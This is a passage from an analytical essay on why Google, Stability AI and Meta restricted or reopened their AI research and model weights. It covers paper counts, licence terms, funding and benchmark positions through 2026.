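*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best count of published papers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Output fell at several of these institutions between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind.

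One would expect that from the reported rules, but there are other explanations. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, and no Google policy applied to them. The cause, whether a real change or a gap in the database, could also account for part of Google's drop. Strauss and colleagues suggest that Google withheld papers for competitive reasons, but they cite the *Financial Times* report for this, so their explanation isn't independent of it. They also point out that DeepMind had taken on responsibility for Gemini. A researcher who moves to a product team will probably write fewer papers even if nobody forbids publishing. Such moves were still happening in 2026, when DeepMind confirmed that it had moved researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers to Gemini and other projects, as PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind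 AI Team* reports.

Companies in general were also becoming less prominent at AI conferences well before Dean's announcement. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. The papers that companies did publish documented their methods better than academic papers did. One explanation the study offers is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, so they have little reason to be vague about it.

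More recent paper counts don't show a collapse. Google presented over 140 papers at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in July 2025 and over 130 a year later, according to Google Research's *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) and *Google at ICML 2026* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 counts for NeurIPS, another large conference, aren't comparable. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2024* (2024) counts over 120 papers from Google Research, while its *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) counts over 175 and includes Google DeepMind.

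The details Google left out about PaLM 2 and Gemini are better evidence of a change than any of these paper totals, because a policy of withholding only the most valuable papers may barely change the count. If Google had held back only the Transformer paper in 2017, its total for that year would have fallen by one.

### The effect on hiring

Sutskever had written in 2016 that OpenAI should share its science for a while because this would help it recruit. If he was right, a laboratory that stops sharing should find recruitment harder. DeepMind did, according to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and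 the firm's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

The publication rules are unlikely to be the main reason people left, given where they went. In the year to August 2026, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues counted 62 generative AI papers from Anthropic and 64 from OpenAI since 2020, against 969 from Google and DeepMind together. Someone who leaves mainly to publish freely would be unlikely to choose either company. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including large offers from competitors and frustration that Google had fallen behind. The rules may matter more for those who left to start their own companies.

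### Was safety the reason?

Hassabis had argued against openness on safety grounds long before ChatGPT. In January 2016, he emailed Musk about interviews in which Musk and others were praising open-source AI. The email, which Internal Tech Emails reprints, prompted Sutskever's remarks on openness. In it, Hassabis said that openness would not "magically solve the safety problem", and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, the essay Sutskever discussed, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

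Hassabis had some interest in talking Musk out of the plan, because his laboratory would compete with OpenAI for researchers. But he made the argument privately, before either company had a chatbot to protect, so it is hard to dismiss as cover for a later commercial decision.

It is also hard to treat the email as the cause of the later rules. DeepMind kept publishing prolifically for years after it, and Dean, who announced the 2023 rule, worked in a different part of Google when it was sent. The rule's design also suggests a commercial motive rather than a safety one. Putting a dangerous technique in a product doesn't make it safer to publish, but the commercial value of keeping it secret does fall once Google has had a head start. The embargo reported in 2025 applied to "strategic" papers, which is also a commercial category. A safety policy would sort papers by the harm they could do,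 and might well speed up publication of those that expose flaws in models. Some people at Google may have welcomed the restrictions for Hassabis's reasons, but everyone quoted about the rules gave competition as the motive.

### Gemini stays closed while Gemma opens

Google launched Gemini in December 2023 and has offered it only through its own products and paid interfaces. Two months later it released the weights of the first Gemma models, which are much smaller and draw on the same research. Google now publishes Gemma's parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on, but keeps those figures secret for the larger Gemini models. Gemma's terms have loosened over time, and the fourth generation, the latest in Lambert's lecture, uses the Apache 2.0 licence.

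Google made a similar split between PaLM and T5 in 2022. It has maintained the split, and kept Gemini closed, through large changes in its competitive position. Nolan (2026) writes in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared because it feared for its search business. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 outperformed every rival, and OpenAI declared its own code red. By August 2026, Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese laboratory on an index of overall performance.

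None of this fits well with the claim that a developer restricts its best model more as its lag shrinks. Google published its most important ideas during years when it was at or near the frontier, so being close to the frontier was not enough to make it secretive. It restricted its papers when a competitor had caught up and seemed able to take its customers. Google was protecting its search business, and had hardly any revenue from language models to protect in February 2023.

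Google's slump in 2026 is a weak test of the other half of the claim, that a company relaxes its restrictions when it falls behind, because the slump was short. Google was already training Gemini 4, which it has since released as another closed model, and a company that expects to be back at the front within months has little reason to start giving its best work away.

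## Why did Stability AI restrict its licences?

Stability AI, a London startup, had no equivalent of Google's search business to pay for its research, and it had given away the product that made it famous. That product, Stable Diffusion, turns a written description into a picture. When Stability published the weights in August 2022, Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) compared the model to OpenAI's DALL-E but noted that Stability had "released the whole thing".

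In a statement to a US House of Representatives hearing in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) said it was "committed to releasing these models openly". By the end of that year it was charging businesses to use its newest models. The main change was in who had to pay, because people could still download most of the weights.

In the table, a small firm has less than $1 million in yearly revenue, and both kinds of firm want to use the model in their business.

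| Step | Hobbyist | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Free | Free | Free |
| SDXL 1.0, July 2023 | Free | Free | Free |
| SDXL Turbo, November 2023 | Free | Must contact Stability | Must contact Stability |
| Paid membership, December 2023 | Free | $20 a month | Negotiated price |
| Stable Diffusion 3, April 2024 | No weights, API only | No weights, API only | No weights, API only |
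| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, June 2024 | Free | From $20 a month | Negotiated price |
| Community License, July 2024 | Free | Free | Negotiated price |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, October 2024 | Free | Free | Negotiated price |
| Main terms in late 2026 | Free | Free | Negotiated price |

### From free models to a membership

The first Stable Diffusion came with a licence called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which forbids certain harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to attach the same terms. Otherwise, people could use the model commercially or non-commercially, as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains. Companies grew up around it, and some raised millions of dollars from investors, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, but they didn't have to pay Stability anything.

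Stability's next big model, SDXL, began under tighter terms. In June 2023 the company gave the weights of version 0.9 only to researchers, who had to apply with an academic email address. But it said an open release would follow within weeks, and one did. Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* called the finished model the best open image generator in the world. The model's licence was a version of the original one.

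SDXL Turbo was Stability AI's first real break from permissive licensing. The company posted the weights in November 2023 for personal and research use and told anyone with commercial plans to get in touch. Image generators of this kind start with random noise and refine it into a picture over many steps, often 50, but Turbo needed only one. Stability AI's *Introducing SDXL Turbo* reports that the model made a small picture in about a fifth of a second on a data-centre chip. That speed makes it cheap to run and therefore attractive to businesses.

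The membership followed within weeks. Personal and research use stayed free, creators and startups paid $20 a month for commercial use, and larger companies negotiated a price. Stability AI wrote that the fees would play "a pivotal role in funding our future research". In VentureBeat's *How is Stability AI going to make money?*, Emad Mostaque, the founder and chief executive, said that nothing would change for existing users. Companies could keep using SDXL 1.0 for free and could now buy the right to use Turbo.

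### The launch of Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI began selling access to Stable Diffusion 3 through its API in April 2024 and promised members the weights "in the near future" (*Stable Diffusion 3 API Now Available*). Christian Laforte, then interim co-chief executive, told VentureBeat that the company wanted to improve the model first (*Stable Diffusion 3 API now available as Stable Assist effort looms*). The wait wasn't unusual, since customers could also use SDXL through Stability's services before its open release.

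More unusually, Stability then published only part of the family, so for the time being it was practising tiered release. According to The Next Web (2024), the models ranged from 800 million parameters to about 8 billion. On 12 June Stability released the weights of Medium, which has 2 billion. Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* directed people who wanted the Large or Ultra versions to the company's chatbot and Discord service.

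Stability later edited that announcement to name a newer licence, but The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) recorded the original terms. The $20 licence was open only to companies with less than $1 million in yearly revenue, less than $1 million in investment and fewer than a million monthly users. A startup with no sales but $2 million in investment therefore had to negotiate, as a multinational did.

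Most users had not yet read the licence when they began to dislike the model for drawing mangled hands and upside-down bodies. They posted many of these images on Reddit, and many blamed Stability for removing sexual images from the training data. Stability confirmed in its research paper that it had filtered out explicit content, but 404 Media could not establish that this caused the problem. Justin Maier runs Civitai, a website where people share customized versions of Stable Diffusion. He thought Stability had been protecting itself from liability rather than protecting users.

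Civitai worried more about the licence than about the model's poor anatomy, which users could try to fix by retraining it. On 17 June it suspended every version of Stable Diffusion 3, along with any model trained on its images. Maier read the licence as giving Stability power over both. Stability was in trouble, and he feared that a new owner might one day demand fees or force Civitai to take down thousands of models.

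Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation company Invoke, accepted that Stability needed a way to make money. But he objected that, as he read the terms, people who customized the model would not own what they had made. He, Maier and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running these models, announced a plan to develop openly licensed alternatives. 404 Media noted that the project was mostly a chat server at that point.

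Civitai's users could refuse the new terms because they already had Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which they could keep using indefinitely. Stability therefore had to persuade them that the new model was worth accepting those terms.

### The Community License

Stability backed down on 5 July, less than three weeks after Civitai's suspension. Its *License Update* admitted that Medium had fallen short and that the licence had caused confusion and concern. Businesses with less than $1 million in yearly revenue no longer had to pay, and Stability dropped the tests for investment and monthly users. It also promised not to limit how many pictures people could make, and never to ask law-abiding users covered by the licence to delete their pictures or customized models.

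The contract (Stability AI, 2024) states that people own the customized models they create, which addresses Keirsey's complaint. It addresses Maier's less fully, because a model trained on Stable Diffusion's pictures still counts as a derivative work and is therefore subject to the terms. Users must also follow an acceptable-use policy that Stability can change at any time.

A year later Stability rewrote its acceptable use policy to ban sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announces that the site is withdrawing Stability's newer models from its image generator, so Civitai must have ended its suspension by then. Civitai also took down fewer than 6,000 pictures. Nobody demanded money, which Maier had feared would happen, but Stability did use its power over models that people had already built on. The new policy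 did not apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, which kept their old licences.

The revenue ceiling can make a small change in sales expensive. Suppose a design studio earns $990,000 a year, including $15,000 from pictures it makes with Stable Diffusion 3.5. It registers with Stability and pays nothing, but under the June 2024 terms it would have paid at least $240 a year.

The next year the studio also wins a $20,000 printing job that has nothing to do with AI. Its revenue is now $1,010,000 and its licence ends, because the ceiling counts income from every source. Moving the AI work into a small subsidiary wouldn't help, since the ceiling also counts the revenue of companies under the same majority ownership. The studio must request an enterprise licence, and Stability sets the price and may refuse. Without one, the studio must stop using the model and delete its copy and any customized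 versions, though it keeps its pictures.

Stability is unlikely to refuse a paying customer, and Stability AI's *Select a license* says that doing so would go against its goals. A customer can also go back to SDXL 1.0, which is free at any level of revenue, so Stability can charge only for the new model's improvements over it. The same page says research is free whatever an organisation earns. The contract is less clear, because it ends "any licenses" held by a commercial user whose revenue passes $1 million.

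In October 2024 Stability also reversed its June decision to publish only Medium. *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* offered the weights of a Large model with 8.1 billion parameters, a faster version of it, and a new Medium with 2.5 billion, all under the Community License. Stability called them its most powerful models yet. Firms of any size could now download a better model than in June. Small firms also paid less than they would have in June, but large firms still had to pay, though SDXL 1.0 had been free to them.

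The $1 million ceiling was still in force in late November 2026, but it doesn't apply to everything Stability makes. Stability AI's *Core Models* (2025) lists the models covered by the Community License and says that each of the others has its own terms. One of those other licences (Stability AI, 2025) is for research and non-commercial use only.

Stability has also gone back to tiered release, this time for music. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, 2026) released the weights of the small and medium versions of Stability's latest audio model, along with the training code. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* reports that the largest version, with 2.7 billion parameters, is available only through an API or to companies with an enterprise licence. Those companies can run it on their own computers, so Stability shares the weights,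 but only with paying customers.

### Did Stability need the money?

Stability raised $101 million in October 2022, the same month Altman proposed that OpenAI release an open model before Stability did. It spent the money quickly. Forbes reported in 2024 that the company had expected to spend about $99 million on computing power in 2023 and earn about $11 million in revenue. At that rate, computing alone would use up nearly all of the investment in a little over a year.

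When Stability announced the membership, The Decoder mentioned rumours that the company was financially unstable, and *Stability AI Launches Commercial Membership Tiers for Generative AI Model Access* (2023) pointed out that more than a year had passed since its last big investment. The shortage of money therefore came before the fees, which Stability itself said were meant to fund its work.

They did not solve the problem. According to The Information, Stability lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024 on revenue of less than $5 million. Mostaque stepped down that March, and Forbes later reported that investors had pushed him out for mismanaging the company. In June a group including Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, invested in the company. Stability appointed Prem Akkaraju as chief executive.

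The membership, at $20 a month, could not have covered Stability's costs. Even 100,000 members would have brought in only $24 million a year, about a quarter of the computing costs that Forbes reported. Stability needed large customers, which probably made the July concession easier. Exempting small firms from the fee gave up little income and won back people who improve its models and make them popular. Some of them may also pay later. *Stability AI*, a profile by the market-research company Sacra, describes developers starting with free copies on their own computers and moving to Stability's paid services as they grow.

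The concession also came within weeks of the rescue, so it is hard to tell how much the users' revolt achieved on its own. A company about to run out of cash might have kept the $20 fee.

Safety doesn't explain why Stability's licence limits free use by revenue. An anonymous hobbyist can use the model for free while a large film studio must pay, although the hobbyist is much harder to trace. Stability did have reason to worry about harm, because the images it used to train earlier versions included child sexual abuse material and people had used customized versions to make more. It responded by filtering its training data and later by tightening its acceptable-use policy, which applies to all users regardless of revenue.

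Stability also still requires large firms to buy a licence, even though its financial emergency has passed. In August 2026 it raised another $76 million, according to gen-ai.news' *Stability AI, maker of image generator Stable Diffusion, raises $76 million* (2026). Stability AI puts the total raised under its new management at $232 million, and its investors include Electronic Arts, Universal Music and Warner Music. The company may have started charging large firms because it was desperate, but it now treats the fees as ordinary business.

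### Black Forest Labs starts with a split

Many of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion had left Stability by mid-2024. Several of them founded Black Forest Labs, a German company that released its first image model, FLUX.1, in three versions on 1 August 2024. The strongest, *pro*, was available only through an API. Anyone could download *dev*, but commercial use required a separate licence. The fastest, *schnell*, had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

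A hobbyist could therefore download two of the three for free. A business could use *schnell* for free but had to pay for anything better, whatever its revenue, whereas Stability charges only businesses above a revenue threshold. The design studio from the earlier example would get a better deal from Stability with revenue of $990,000, because Stability's best downloadable image model would be free. At $1,010,000 it would have to pay Stability, but it could still use *schnell* for free.

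Black Forest Labs had just raised $31 million and had no old bills to pay when it restricted its models, so it wasn't trying to escape a crisis. Its founders had seen other companies build businesses on Stable Diffusion while Stability struggled, and that very likely influenced them. A developer can evidently limit free use simply because it needs something to sell. But Black Forest Labs had never been fully open, so we can't tell from its case whether companies become less open as they catch up.

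### How close was Stability to the best image models?

Most of the evidence comes from Stability, which had an interest in making its own models look good. In July 2023 it compared SDXL only with other open models and did not claim that it beat the closed ones. In April 2024 it said that human judges had rated Stable Diffusion 3 as good as or better than DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, two leading closed models, at drawing lettering and following instructions. A model can do both well and still make an ugly picture. That October it claimed that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large followed instructions better than any other model on the market and that its picture quality rivalled that of much larger models.

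If these claims are right, Stability was near the frontier both in 2022, when it let everyone use its model for free, and in 2024, when it no longer did. In that case its position hardly changed, so a change in position can't explain the new terms. If Stability was exaggerating and had fallen behind, it tightened its terms as it got further from the frontier, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers become more restrictive as they approach it.

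Stability AI's conduct between April and October 2024 best fits the idea that developers stop releasing weights as they near the frontier. The company said it had matched its closed competitors, and it didn't release the weights of the larger versions of Stable Diffusion 3. But in October it made a stronger claim for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and released the weights the same day.

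## What did Meta close after 2025, and what did it open again?

Unlike Stability AI, Meta did not depend on its models for money. It makes nearly all of its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services, so it could afford to give language models away, and for almost three years it was the best-known company doing so. On 8 April 2026 it launched a model called Muse Spark but did not release its weights. Six months later it published the weights of an updated Muse Spark, three days after launching a stronger model that it kept closed.

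### The Llama years

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and at first gave it only to researchers who applied, for non-commercial work. In early March somebody posted the weights online, where anyone could get them. That July, Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2, under a licence that let almost any business use the model for free. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission. The leak had shown that outside developers were eager to build on a Meta model, though it is hard to know how much this influenced the decision to publish Llama 2. Meta admitted in its paper on Llama 2 that the model was well behind GPT-4.

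Even then, Meta did not publish everything. In June 2023, while it was preparing to give away Llama 2, it described Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. Meta withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse, of which fraud is an obvious example.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended releasing models openly in a July 2024 letter, arguing that Meta could do so because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025, and Meta was accused of training it on test questions, which an executive denied (Fortune, 2026). In a July 2025 memo about "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

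By then he was rebuilding the company's AI research. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Meta made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, took nine months to produce Muse Spark.

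### The closed Muse Spark

People could use Muse Spark for free in Meta's apps, and a few selected partners could access it through an API. Meta withheld the weights and disclosed less about its research than before, leaving out the model's size, architecture and training data.

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines about ten tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. Its announcement *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's model of that name a score of 52 and ranked it fourth in the world. Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of Meta's two released Llama 4 models, had scored 18 a year earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates Meta's progress, because Maverick answered immediately while Muse Spark could reason at length first, but Meta had clearly caught up a great deal. The same announcement calls Muse Spark the first Meta model without open weights. That is true of Meta's flagship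 language models since Llama 2, but Meta had already withheld the weights of Voicebox, a speech model.

Wang told Bloomberg that Meta had kept Muse Spark closed because early training revealed elevated risks, including biological ones, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. He also said that the old open-source approach no longer suited Meta's most advanced models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), published three weeks after the launch, concluded that the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", its own assistant, but that conclusion doesn't cover a release of the weights.

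On launch day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Developers were still disappointed by the change, since many had built projects on Llama. Osmani, a software engineer who collected their reactions, wrote that he understood the decision and hoped Meta would revisit it.

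### How close Meta was at each release

Artificial Analysis has made several large changes to its index. Muse Spark scored 52 in April, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) lists it at 43 in July. Scores in each row of the table come from about the same date, so they can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Meta model | Launched | Score | A leading closed rival | A leading open-weight rival |
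|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 52 | 57 (GPT-5.4) | Below 52 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 51 (GLM-5.2) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | 61 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 60 (GLM-5.3) |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | No figure |

All five were closed at launch. Meta's gap to the leading closed models widened from 5 points to 9 in July, then narrowed to 2. Its position against open-weight models changed more. In April, no open-weight model scored as high as Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) shows that by August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 3 points ahead of Meta's best model.

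Observers disagree about when Meta reached the frontier. Patience (2026), in the industry analyst's newsletter *Patience on AI*, says it did so with Muse Wonder. But Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) had used the headline "Meta reaches the frontier" six weeks earlier. At that time, a preview version for Meta's partners scored 62, behind only two of Anthropic's models.

The September result may have been too favorable. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, a continually updated page, now gives the preview version 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models. The index has become harder and newer rivals have appeared, which would explain much of the fall. But Artificial Analysis also rebuilt the index in late October to use mostly private test data, which may have lowered the score too. The safer conclusion is that Meta was near the frontier from April and possibly at it from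 September.

### Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's essay

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in 16 months. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta trained it by distillation, meaning that it learned from the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. Its compressed weights take up about 18 gigabytes, so it can run on a powerful laptop. Meta chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which it had never used for an open-weight Llama model.

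Glimmer was far behind the best models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scored it at 35, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 on the version of the index then in use. A September list also gave Muse Spark 1.2 a score of 57, and it gave Claude Opus 5, the best closed model at Glimmer's launch, 63. Glimmer therefore trailed the closed frontier by about 28 points. It probably trailed Kimi K3 by about 25, if Kimi's lead over Muse Spark 1.2 was about the same on both versions of the index. It was also slightly behind Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, a model of similar size, which scored 38.

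Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on the same day. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and that American open models were needed to challenge Chinese ones from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposed restricting access to foreign open models and instead wanted Washington to remove obstacles facing American developers, including their disadvantage in obtaining training data.

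Meta had a stake in the policy debate that the essay was part of. Policymakers will be more receptive to a company that wants looser rules on training data if it presents itself as America's answer to China. Nolan notes that the commitment gave Meta a political case for government support. She also suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors that it could still compete.

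Alongside the essay, Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. That was a much bigger promise than Glimmer, because Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model on the market.

Zuckerberg went further in a September interview, complaining that some labs are "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He said he was much more worried about a small number of people controlling something so capable. His complaint was about models that nobody outside a company can use, so it doesn't commit Meta to publishing weights. But at about that time, Meta itself was offering the strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3 only to partners.

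### October's two releases

On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and a more powerful version, Muse Wonder Full. Both are meant for long tasks that people hand over to an AI agent, such as working through an insurance claim. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes mixed results against the leading closed models. Muse Wonder Full passed 13.1% of the tasks in a demanding legal test, while its nearest rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 8.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Muse Wonder Full at rebuilding complete programs from scratch, by 70.5% to 59%. Meta ran many of these tests itself and cautioned that it may not have set up its competitors' models in the best way.

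Three days later Meta kept its August promise by publishing Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each fragment of text. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) shows it running on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory.

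It is harder to establish whether Muse Spark Open was the best American open-weight model. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) gives Meta's results on JobBench, a test of work by AI agents: 61.8 for Muse Spark Open, 31.1 for Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines, and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. But on the day of Meta's release, Artificial Analysis announced that a newer Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was the leading American open-weight model. Artificial Analysis may not have tested Meta's model yet.

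By Meta's own figures, Muse Spark Open trails Chinese models in coding. It scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Kimi K3 scored 85, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 also beat Meta's model. Artificial Analysis had measured the closed Muse Spark 1.2 at 80% in August, so the safety training may have reduced the open version's skill, although a different test setup could also explain the difference. Muse Spark Open did better at choosing and using software tools. In a test where models get 220 tools and aren't told which ones a task requires, it scored 89.2 and beat every rival Meta listed, including the Chinese models.

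The best independent guide to the open model's general ability is still Muse Spark 1.2, the closed model Meta built it from. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 was seven points behind the best closed model and three behind Kimi K3. Both gaps had probably grown by mid-October, since Anthropic had released stronger models and GLM-5.3 had also overtaken Muse Spark. Meta's release made a strong American model available for download, but the most capable open-weight model was still Chinese.

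### The Muse licence

Meta did not use Apache 2.0 for the much stronger Muse Spark Open. It wrote a new Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" it said would let many developers use the model for free. Riley sets out the main conditions:

- Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or to ship it inside their own software.
- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once it has more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months.
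- Products built on the model must display the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".
- Nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

The weights are also gated on Hugging Face, according to the software company Mixpeek, so users have to log in and accept conditions before they can download them.

Suppose Harbour, the invented maker of medical translation software, has $50 million in yearly revenue. It can build Muse Spark Open into a program that hospitals install, pay Meta nothing and display the label. If it starts selling general access to the model through an API, it needs an agreement with Meta. A hosting company with $15 million in yearly revenue can sell the same access without an agreement until its revenue grows too large. The boundary could be hard to draw if Harbour runs its translation program on its own servers, because its customers would arguably be paying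 for a hosted service.

Unlike Stability's licence, Meta's lets large companies use the model for free but restricts those that would resell it. This makes sense if Meta is protecting its own API, where it had been selling access to Muse Spark 1.2 since August. Otherwise, a large hosting company with cheaper computers could use Meta's weights to take that business. Moonshot used the same $20 million figure for Kimi K3, so Meta may also have been following an arrangement that had become common.

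Several hosting companies, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, offered Muse Spark Open from the first day. Meta was evidently willing to let other companies sell it, as long as the larger ones reached an agreement with Meta.

Chen (2026) reports both the release and its conditions in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. In one respect, the licence is stricter than Llama 2's, which required permission only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a handful of technology giants. The new licence's threshold for hosting companies is $20 million in revenue, which a company can reach while it is still fairly small.

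### Safety, sales and politics

Meta had a specific safety reason to withhold Muse Wonder's weights. Riley reports that, in the model card, Meta does not rule out that Muse Wonder Full would reach the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower". Some of these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous requests and answers. Meta can run them on its own computers, but a person who downloads the weights can leave them out.

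The safety explanation is less convincing for the original Muse Spark. Wang said biological risks had kept it closed in April, yet Meta published the weights of a more capable successor about six months later, in October. Meta said the successor, Muse Spark Open, had received extra safety training to address those risks and met the thresholds in its risk framework, but it had not yet published the full evaluation report. The marginal risk had also fallen since April, because people could now download Chinese models that were at least as capable. Either the extra training or the lower marginal risk could justify the release, even if the original concern was sincere.

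Wang described a more general policy in October, when he told Bloomberg that Meta usually doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). It is unclear why performance would be a reason, since publishing the weights doesn't make a model work any worse, but he may have meant Meta's performance against its competitors. The policy also fits awkwardly with Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, which gave "we want everyone to have access to the best models" as a reason for the release. Meta had released its best model three days earlier without making it available to download.

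Reporters mostly offered financial explanations. Faridi (2026), in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, connects Muse Wonder with Meta's effort to earn subscription income outside advertising. Meta had begun charging for API access in July, so the premise of Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, that Meta had no such business to protect, no longer held. But Meta charged little. *Meta Sparks A Price War* puts the cost of running Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, less than any other model that scored at least as high, except one from OpenAI. The low prices suggest that Meta cared more about winning customers than about immediate profit.

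Patience doubts that the plan will work. In his view, neither Muse Wonder, which Meta wants to sell, nor Muse Spark Open, which it gives away, brings in any direct income. The claim about money is too strong, given the API, but his explanation is reasonable. He argues that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force through which to sell Muse Wonder, and that many possible buyers will find Muse Spark Open good enough. If he is right, publishing the weights had a commercial cost, which Meta accepted for something else, such as influence over developers or support in Washington.

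Kitson also links the open release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but this probably explains little of the decision. The exemption covers only truly open-source models, and Meta's restrictions on hosting and military use make it doubtful that Muse Spark Open qualifies. It also excludes models that pose systemic risks, and a model this capable could well be one of them.

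### Did Meta close because it had caught up?

Meta's first retreat from openness is evidence against the claim that a developer restricts its best model more as it nears the frontier. In July 2024, Meta described the largest version of Llama 3.1 as competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best closed models, and still published its weights. Meta had grown more cautious by the time of Zuckerberg's July 2025 memo, when it had just released a disappointing model and was falling behind. If the claim were right, Meta should have been relaxing its restrictions at that point.

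The claim could still hold if Meta was acting on an expectation of reaching the frontier. It was about to spend billions of dollars on catching up, and a company that expects to succeed may decide beforehand not to release the resulting model's weights. This is plausible, but it makes the claim much harder to test, because almost any ambitious company expects to catch up.

After 2025, Meta behaved as the claim predicts. It withheld the weights of Muse Spark, the model that brought it back near the frontier, and of every later flagship at launch. It published weights only for a small model and, later, for one it had already surpassed. Alibaba also reopened some of its models after a closed period.

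The idea that companies close their models once they depend on revenue from them fits Meta less well. When Meta closed Muse Spark in April, it offered the model for free in its apps, had no public API and could rely on advertising income. The only revenue from the model it could have been protecting was revenue it hoped to earn later.

Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 while it was Meta's strongest model. If Meta had done so immediately, when it was seven points from the frontier, the release could have been the best evidence against the main claim. But Meta released the weights 71 days after the model's closed launch, and in that time it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. The dates fit two explanations: the extra safety training may have caused the delay, or Meta may have been waiting until it had something better to sell.

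## Did other developers close their models as they caught up?

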